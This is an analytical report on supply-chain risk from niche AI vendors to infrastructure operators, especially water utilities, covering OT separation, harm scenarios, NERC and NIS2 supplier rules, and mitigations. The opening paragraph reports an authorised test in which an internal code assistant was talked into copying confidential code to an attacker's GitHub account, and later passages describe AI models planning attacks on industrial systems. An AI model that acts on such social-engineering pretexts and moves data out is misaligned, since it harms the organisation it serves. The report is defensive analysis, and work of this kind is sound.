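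Mandiant demonstrated a related weakness in an authorised test that Pogorelec describes. The testers persuaded an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code that it was part of an approved security exercise. They gave it a token for an account they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. The assistant copied confidential code to that account, and the company's controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved destination. Vetting GitHub more thoroughly would not have prevented this, because GitHub was working as intended.

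## What harm an AI vendor's failure can do to an infrastructure operator

Customers of Salesloft and Context.ai lost data and credentials when those companies were breached. An infrastructure operator could suffer the same losses, but the warning's fourth premise matters most if a vendor's failure could also interrupt an essential service. Whether that could happen at the water utility depends largely on how well its office systems are separated from the machines that run the pumps.

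### How operators separate office systems from OT

A well-run utility keeps its office computers and its control systems on different networks, with a firewall between them that allows only a short list of connections. Many operators add a buffer network between the two. The control system copies its pump readings to a server there, and office staff read the copy, so they don't need to contact a controller. Some controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program when it is turned to "run". An attacker who takes over an engineer's mailbox through an AI assistant still has to get past these barriers.

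Some connections have to cross them. Engineers and equipment suppliers log in remotely to fix faults at night. An engineer may use the same laptop to read email and to connect to a controller. Data feeds carry readings out to planning and maintenance software, and sometimes to an outside AI service. An attacker can't send commands back through a feed that only runs outwards, but can send them through a remote login or an infected laptop.

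Operators don't always know which connections they have. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that attackers were reaching water systems through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed, and that these modems may not appear in records or routine scans.

Most niche AI services probably reach only an operator's office systems. They usually run in a browser, and control-system computers often can't browse the internet. They also do office work, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents. The sewer-video site needs only footage. This is an inference from what the products do, not a count, and there are exceptions. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists AI uses among infrastructure operators that range from dashboards for control-system data to balancing electricity loads in real time.

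The separation also protects some sectors much better than others. A hospital's patient records, prescriptions and appointments run on ordinary IT, so a failure on the office side can directly delay treatment. A telephone company is similarly exposed because its service consists largely of computers passing data to each other.

### What else must go wrong

The table ranks five harms at the water utility, from the least direct threat to the water supply to the most direct.

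| Harm | Example | What else must go wrong before customers lose water |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal or commercial data | A thief copies customers' names and unpaid bills | The data must also help someone break into OT |
| Leaked diagrams, credentials or maintenance plans | A thief copies a map of the control network | An attacker must use the map, get into OT and do damage that staff can't quickly correct |
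| Wrong advice | An AI tool rates a badly cracked water main as sound | An engineer must trust the rating, and other inspections must miss the crack |
| Loss of a service that staff rely on | A maintenance-planning service closes overnight | Staff must lack a substitute for long enough that equipment fails |
| Failure of an AI system linked to controllers | A pump-scheduling service sends harmful commands | The controllers' own limits must let the commands through, and staff must take over too late |

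Leaks of personal and commercial data are probably the most common of these harms, since most services hold such data. They can be expensive and distressing even though they don't interrupt the water supply.

SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector, in August 2026. According to Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, the files include system designs and the configurations of particular customers. He expects attackers to use AI models to turn such documents into tools made for that supplier's equipment. Micro-Comm is not an AI vendor, but an AI service that searches engineering documents could hold similar material. The layout of forty pumping stations may stay the same for decades, so leaked plans could be useful to attackers long after the utility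 has changed its passwords.

An AI tool can give an operator wrong advice even when nobody has attacked it. West Yost, an engineering consultancy, notes that generative AI can drift or hallucinate (produce false statements) without registering as an anomaly. Well-known vendors and vendors with excellent security could also cause this harm, so it is a poor reason to single out niche vendors. A niche product's one disadvantage here is that it has fewer customers to notice and report errors.

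A start-up with twelve employees is much more likely to go out of business than Google. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, expects an AI market correction at some point and asks what operators would do if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust, so a product might or might not survive under a new owner. Losing the service in the first month of use would be a nuisance, but losing it after five years could do more harm because the staff who knew how to do the work without it may have left.

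An AI system that controls equipment can cause harm with the fewest further failures. IT Brief Australia describes a scenario from the research company Gartner in which a badly configured model misclassifies normal electricity demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain why such systems may fail when operators need them most. AI handles uncertainty that its designers could represent statistically, but it performs poorly when one failure sets off others in ways its training did not cover. They argue for "bounded autonomy", which would mean, for example, letting the AI adjust a pump's speed only within fixed limits.

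The harm depends less on the vendor's size than on what the system can do. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts AI uses by consequence into four levels, from low to highest.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a control link could matter. Suppose five of the utility's AI services hold network diagrams or credentials, and each has a 2% chance of a breach a year. The yearly chance of at least one breach is about 9.6%. Suppose also that an attacker uses the stolen material in 10% of cases, gets into OT in 10% of those, and causes damage that staff can't handle in 30% of those. The yearly chance of an outage is then 0.096 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.03%.

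A single service that controls pumps might also have a 2% chance of a breach. If a quarter of such breaches led to harmful commands, and staff again failed to cope in 30% of cases, the yearly chance of a water outage would be 0.15%, five times the combined chance from the other five services.

### Carnegie and Lee on AI in control systems

Two recent publications argue that AI is moving towards this more dangerous position. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

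They warn that because AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, infrastructure and AI could each cause the other to fail. As AI replaces workers, they add, fewer people will be able to step in when something fails. If an AI-enabled control system failed at a utility, they write, the power or water might be cut off. They propose starting now to apply established methods for introducing new technology safely, before changes become too difficult and expensive.

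In the paper's preface, Pendleton and colleagues recall their 2024 study of the risks of relying on a handful of cloud companies, and observe that AI investment is also concentrated in a few firms. They worry about companies so large that everyone depends on them, whereas TrendAI's concern is with those too obscure for anyone to examine.

Lee comes closer to TrendAI's concern. He writes that early users are already putting AI applications and controllers into operation, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He says pressure from boards and investors to do this shortens testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors, but he gives no figures for either effect.

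He mainly argues that operators need to see what is happening in their OT before they add AI to it. Many operators monitor only their office networks, so when a pump stops they can't tell whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. An AI system that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause and makes the records harder to interpret. Dragos says one hacking group spent months mapping control systems across US infrastructure, and another attacked renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025.

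Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it benefits if operators agree. Lee also cites Dragos's finding that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Organisations that can afford comprehensive monitoring probably have more security staff, so monitoring may explain only part of the gap. The argument about finding causes doesn't depend on these figures, because nobody can investigate an event that no system recorded.

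### The missing outage

Gartner's scenario of a regional blackout, Carnegie's of dry pipes and Lee's of a vanished vendor are hypothetical. The thefts from Vercel, Binance and Salesloft's customers were real, but none is known to have interrupted a water, power or health service. The fourth premise therefore lacks a confirmed case of a niche AI vendor's failure causing an outage or a safety incident.

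This is only weak evidence against the premise. Few niche services are likely to control equipment so far, and an operator that doesn't monitor its OT may never learn that an AI service caused a fault. An operator that does find out might not name the vendor publicly.

A lack of publicly reported outages does not rule out a serious problem, because outages can go unreported. Suppose 1,000 operators use niche AI services for a year and no outage becomes public. If every outage would have been made public along with its cause, we could be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below about 0.3% per operator. If only one in ten would have been, the limit rises to about 3%, or 30 outages a year among the 1,000 operators.

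### Rival risks

Attackers have already disrupted water supplies in a much simpler way. In late July 2026, they reached controllers that were open to the internet and changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control some equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. CISA adds boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. CISA later counted more than 100 water systems attacked in July, SC Media reports. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

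Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. The attackers did not need to break into an AI vendor to reach them. How badly each utility suffered depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual control. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups from third parties, which may have helped the attackers repeat their success. Operators therefore have reason to check suppliers of every kind.

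Old equipment makes this harder to fix. An AI start-up can often repair a flaw in its website the same day, but once a manufacturer stops supporting a controller, it no longer releases security updates. Replacing the controller may mean shutting down part of the plant. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, who says that operators can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. Strand was responding to a report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a US group that campaigns for better OT security, and he calls the report's advice good but 15 or 20 years late.

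The OT Cyber Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November, after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, the use of AI to defend OT, and keeping services running during a disruption. It starts from the danger of attackers who use AI rather than from the AI products that operators buy.

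Its most useful figure applies to both dangers. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Many of the other organisations could presumably keep part of their service going. But manual operation is the last safeguard in most rows of the table above, and few operators seem able to rely on it for long.

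Research from October 2026 suggests that AI could make OT attacks easier to plan. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36% and the best American one 5%. Frenos did not name the models, and its co-founder said that better supporting software could have improved their results.

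Even a successful plan may not lead to a successful attack, because the equipment may not behave as the plan assumes and staff may intervene. But attackers have begun to use AI in real break-ins. Alspach describes a January 2026 attack on the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. After breaking into the utility's IT, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to explore its network. With Claude's help, they identified a gateway to industrial equipment and a platform for managing it, then researched how to get in. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) notes that attackers might previously have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals.

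### Whether the risk is "major"

The best argument for the word "major" is that these risks multiply each other. The models in Frenos's tests worked from information about their targets, and a leak from an AI vendor could give an attacker such information about a real utility. If AI raised the attacker's chance of using stolen plans to get into OT from 10% to 30% in the earlier calculation, a utility's yearly chance of an outage through leaked plans would triple to about 0.09%, even if vendors' security stayed the same. Across 1,000 similar utilities, that would average nearly one outage a year. A small vendor that serves thirty utilities could also leak all their plans at once.

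The counterargument is that most of the steps between a vendor's breach and an outage depend on weaknesses that the utility can fix without knowing anything about its AI vendors. An attacker who finds a controller exposed to the internet with a default password doesn't need a stolen network diagram. The diagram is also much less useful if no controller is exposed, remote logins go through a guarded gateway, and staff can run the pumps by hand.

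For interruptions to water or power, the case against calling the risk "major" is currently stronger than the case for it, because attackers have repeatedly caused disruption through exposed controllers and are not known to have done so through a niche AI vendor. "Major" is easier to defend for the loss of confidential data, particularly at a hospital. A security officer at the water utility who can do only one project this year should therefore disconnect an exposed modem before reviewing a transcription app. If the utility has no exposed equipment, or if a start-up's software can switch the utility's pumps on and off, the AI vendor may deserve attention first.

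## What the rules require and what operators can do

A security officer can more easily get money to check AI vendors if the law requires it. North America's binding grid standards apply to a vendor only if its product is part of an important control system or controls access to one. The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of essential services, applies to the suppliers of almost any system an operator uses in its work.

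### The grid standard on suppliers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, which it calls the bulk electric system. In the United States, they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards don't apply to water utilities.

The standard on suppliers is CIP-013, and its second version has applied since October 2022. A power company must write a plan for managing the security risks of what it buys, follow the plan, and have a senior manager approve it at least every 15 months. The plan must include a way to assess risks before a purchase and cover six topics, including how vendors report incidents and known flaws, how the company checks that software is genuine, and how it controls vendors' remote access.

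Among control systems, these duties cover only those of high or medium impact, such as those in large control centres and major power stations. Under the definitions in force, which NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) reproduces, a device counts if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably, even if the device has a spare. The duties also cover systems that control or monitor access to these control systems, so an AI program that watches for suspicious logins could fall under CIP-013 even though it controls no equipment.

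The standard regulates the company's process more than the result. It does not cover the terms of a contract or whether the vendor keeps to them. Energy Central, a site for the power industry, notes that NERC drafted almost all of these standards before generative AI became important, so they contain nothing for or against it. An AI product has to meet the same requirements as any other product.

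NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the high and medium categories under those tests. Many wind, solar and battery sites are individually too small to qualify, though an attack on many of them at once could affect the whole grid.

### The EU's duty on suppliers

NIS2 covers energy, transport, health care, drinking water and several other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, and to some smaller ones. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so details and enforcement differ. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

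Article 21 requires operators to manage risks to the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". This must include supply-chain security, which covers operators' relationships with their "direct suppliers or service providers". They must consider each direct supplier's particular weaknesses, product quality and security practices, including how it develops software.

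The measures must also be proportionate to the risk, the cost and the operator's size. An EU water utility could reasonably spend ten minutes vetting a website that drafts retirement speeches and several days vetting a service that stores its network diagrams.

The word "direct" leaves out suppliers further up the chain. If the utility buys a transcription service, the start-up that runs it is a direct supplier, but the model provider that processes the text is not. An explanatory passage in the directive mentions that operators could also consider indirect suppliers, but does not require it. The utility can still ask the start-up how it checks its own suppliers, since that is part of the start-up's security practices.

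### Three AI services under both rules

The table shows how both rules apply to AI services at a power company with high- or medium-impact systems. The last column is for a company that also operates in the EU and is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

| AI service | CIP-013 | NIS2, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcriber in the office | Outside | Inside |
| Assistant on an engineer's laptop with control-system files | Usually outside | Inside |
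| Forecast that staff use to plan the next day | Probably outside | Inside |
| Forecast that automatically adjusts generators | Probably inside | Inside |

The transcriber fails the 15-minute test because the grid keeps running without it. But if engineers discuss the control network in a recorded meeting, the transcript may contain protected information. NERC's definition covers information that could help someone break into a grid control system, such as a network layout, though not a device name by itself. CIP-011 requires the company to protect this information wherever it goes. The company may therefore break CIP-011 by using a vendor that CIP-013 did not require it to assess.

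The files on the engineer's laptop are probably protected information too, so an assistant that uploads them raises the same problem. NAES, a power-industry services company, advises reviewing AI that affects such information in the same way as other tools. If the engineer connects the laptop to a protected control network for 30 consecutive days or less, the laptop counts as a temporary device. Another standard, CIP-010, then requires the company to guard against malicious code on it, but CIP-013 still doesn't apply.

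A bad forecast of tomorrow's demand would normally take hours to cause trouble. If a program adjusted generators every five minutes using a forecast, misuse could do harm within 15 minutes. The company would then face a practical obstacle. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the current standards assume the company owns and controls the hardware, whereas a start-up's model probably runs on rented cloud servers. The company therefore has a good reason to limit the tool to advising its staff, which is also safer.

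NIS2 is less clear about an engineer who opens a free transcription account without telling anyone. Lawyers could argue over whether the vendor is the company's direct supplier when the company never chose it. The company still has to manage risks to its own systems, and Article 21 also requires access control and asset management. But a duty to assess suppliers doesn't help the company find one it has missed.

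### Planned changes to the grid standards

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a third version of CIP-013 as part of a package that accommodates virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The new version takes effect in 2028, though companies can adopt it earlier. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that cloud services may widen a company's supply-chain duties, and that the company remains responsible for work it hands to a vendor. During an audit, the company may need documents from the vendor overnight, which a start-up with twelve employees could struggle to provide.

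A fourth version would deal with vendors that change after the purchase. FERC ordered the changes (Federal Register, 2025). Under NERC's April 2026 draft, described in *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026), a company installing a product would first have to repeat any risk assessment more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones. It would also have to reassess products already in use, but the draft sets no interval, so a company could still overlook an AI model that its vendor replaced between assessments. NERC has to finish by 21 May 2027, and the rules would start at least 18 months after approval, so they are unlikely to apply before 2029.

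NERC is also considering a parallel set of standards for cloud services, which Morgan Lewis describes as at an early stage. For each system, a company could follow either the existing standards or the new ones, which would require security results instead of particular controls on particular hardware. The project's target date is the end of 2027. None of these changes would bring an ordinary office transcription tool under CIP-013.

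### What government guidance adds

The December 2025 principles on AI in OT, from CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies, are voluntary. Wills explains in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* that the four principles cover understanding AI, considering where to use it, governance, and keeping AI-enabled systems safe. The agencies also advise operators to press OT vendors to be open about the AI in their products. This advice is useful for the forecasting tool but less so for the office transcriber, which the guidance was not written to cover.

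In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued voluntary guidance on adopting agentic AI services. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, summarises the risks in *Securing AI* (2026). Agents often hold more permissions than they need, and an attacker who takes over a tool can use the connected agent's authority. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. At the utility, an assistant that an engineer approved for one task in the morning might still be able to read every maintenance file that evening.

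The US standards agency NIST is writing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and Darktrace still called the profile "upcoming" in June 2026. The finished profile would be voluntary. It has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Outside vendors fall mainly under the first part, which includes the AI supply chain.

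In an August 2026 report on how advanced AI changes the threat to infrastructure operators, Trend Micro made eight recommendations to them. Its top priorities are for operators to keep a complete inventory of OT equipment, use virtual patching long term (blocking attacks on a known flaw without changing the flawed device), and contain break-ins quickly. The other five include AI-based detection for OT and cooperation with governments. These steps would limit the damage from many kinds of attack, but none specifically covers choosing or checking AI vendors.

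### Measures that don't depend on vetting

An operator can reduce its risk from AI vendors in several ways, but the problem TrendAI warns about requires measures that work even when nobody knows about the service.

| Measure | Does it work if vetting missed the service? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking known AI services | No, if the catalogue also lacks the service | Filter and upkeep |
| Allowing only approved websites | Yes, on the operator's network and computers | Delays and requests for access |
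| Offering an approved alternative | Partly, if it does the same job | Licences and training |
| Limiting permissions and token lifetimes | Yes, for services connected to work accounts | Administrators' time and extra logins |
| Filtering what staff send | Partly, where the filter can read the data | False alarms |
| Keeping an inventory | No | Staff time |
| Planting canary tokens | Yes, if a thief takes and uses one | Set-up and false alarms |
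| Planning for a vendor's loss | Yes, if the plan covers the task | Practice and spare capacity |

Darktrace's *The Attack Surface* gives survey figures for some of these controls. Sixty per cent of organisations controlled access to AI tools by identity or role, 54% used data-loss filters, 39% blocked public AI tools, and 34% filtered prompts or other inputs and outputs. The figures show how common the controls are but provide little evidence of how well they work.

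A rule that blocks "all AI except approved services" still lets through any AI service missing from the filter's catalogue. Allowing only approved websites closes this gap but takes much more staff time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the water utility has 600 office staff and each asks for one new website every two months. At ten minutes a request, answering them takes 50 hours a month. The same rule takes very little time to run for control-system computers, which rarely need the web.

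Operators could offer staff an approved alternative. A general AI assistant at £20 a month for each of those 600 employees would cost £144,000 a year. It could replace an unknown transcription app and several writing tools, but probably not software that finds cracks in sewers. Operators would therefore still need specialised vendors, whose products most resemble the niche tools TrendAI warns about.

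Administrators can usually require their own approval before any outside app connects to a work mailbox. This requirement applies to every outside app, however obscure, but it doesn't stop staff from uploading files by hand.

Shorter token lifetimes help less than they seem to, because a thief could still copy years of old mail in the first hour. If tokens expire after 90 days, one stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. A seven-day limit reduces that to three and a half days, but staff have to log in to each service about 52 times a year instead of four. Limiting the app to one folder would also protect old mail outside that folder.

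A data-loss filter scans for labelled documents, card numbers or other patterns before a file leaves the network. It can check files going to an unknown site if it can read the encrypted traffic, but it can't detect what people say into a transcription app on a phone. False alarms are a serious problem because sensitive uploads are rare. Suppose staff make 5,000 uploads a day, ten of which contain control-system information. A filter that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 59 alerts, of which nine are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes nearly five hours a day.

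An inventory of AI services helps when a known vendor announces a breach and the officer has to cancel tokens quickly, though it can't include services that nobody has found. Darktrace recommends recording each system's owner, the type of data it receives, its intended use and its level of risk. The utility should also record where to revoke each service's access.

Operators can plant **canary tokens**, such as fake logins that trigger an alert when used, in their own files. Researchers have used these tokens to catch thieves at AI providers. A utility that put a fake login in a folder of maintenance documents would be alerted if an employee uploaded the folder to an unknown AI service and a thief there tried the login. Putting a different token in each folder would show which documents leaked, though not necessarily which vendor leaked them. Setting up a few tokens takes hours.

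**Losing a vendor.** The officer can't plan for the closure of a sewer-video start-up without knowing that the engineers use it, but a plan for several weeks without automatic crack detection works whichever vendor they use. The utility would need recent copies of its inspection results in a format that other software can open, and at least two people who can still assess the footage themselves. Practising the plan for a day each year takes some working time, but it would reveal whether staff relied on a tool that nobody had mentioned.

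### The dispute over blocking

One argument for blocking is that the security officer doesn't have to review services that staff can't use. The officer also doesn't have to judge a vendor's security, which helps when the vendor has published nothing.

Critics reply that employees still need to do the work. If the utility blocks a transcription site, the engineer may record the next meeting with a personal phone and a free account, leaving the officer with no logs, filter or contract. In the sponsored article *Fighting the Shadow AI Threat*, Coker (2026) urges security chiefs to gain control of AI use quickly without harming productivity. Trend Micro's suggestion that reactive security leads to workarounds fits this worry, but the company didn't measure what staff did after a block.

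Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) gives another argument against relying on blocking. It calls approved AI the "primary risk surface" because mainstream, permitted tools account for most corporate AI activity and data. Zscaler sells products that control both approved and unapproved AI, and the volume of data a well-defended vendor handles doesn't prove that it is the most likely to leak data. Still, an operator that puts all its effort into blocking niche tools would neglect most of its AI use.

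The published evidence doesn't establish how often blocked staff move to personal accounts, and an operator's own logs can't either. If visits to AI sites fall by 80% after a block, staff may have stopped using AI or switched to using it on their phones, and the logs would look the same. A better test would be to introduce the block at some offices before others and survey staff anonymously at all of them.

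If using a service on a personal phone is three times as risky as using it on a work computer, blocking lowers the total risk only if fewer than a third of the blocked uses move to phones, which is what such a test would need to find. The relative risk depends on the kind of harm. A private account usually holds no token for the work mailbox, so moving to a phone may reduce the danger to that mailbox. But text that an employee types into a private account is harder to trace or delete.

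Blocking is more likely to work against specialised services that need large work files than against general chatbots and note-takers. Staff can easily get round a block on transcription apps by using a phone, which already has a microphone. Moving two gigabytes of sewer footage, or a folder of controller files, from an office server to a personal account takes more effort, and the operator can block that route too. The utility could block unknown services that receive such files and offer an approved transcriber, so that the engineer has less reason to use a phone.
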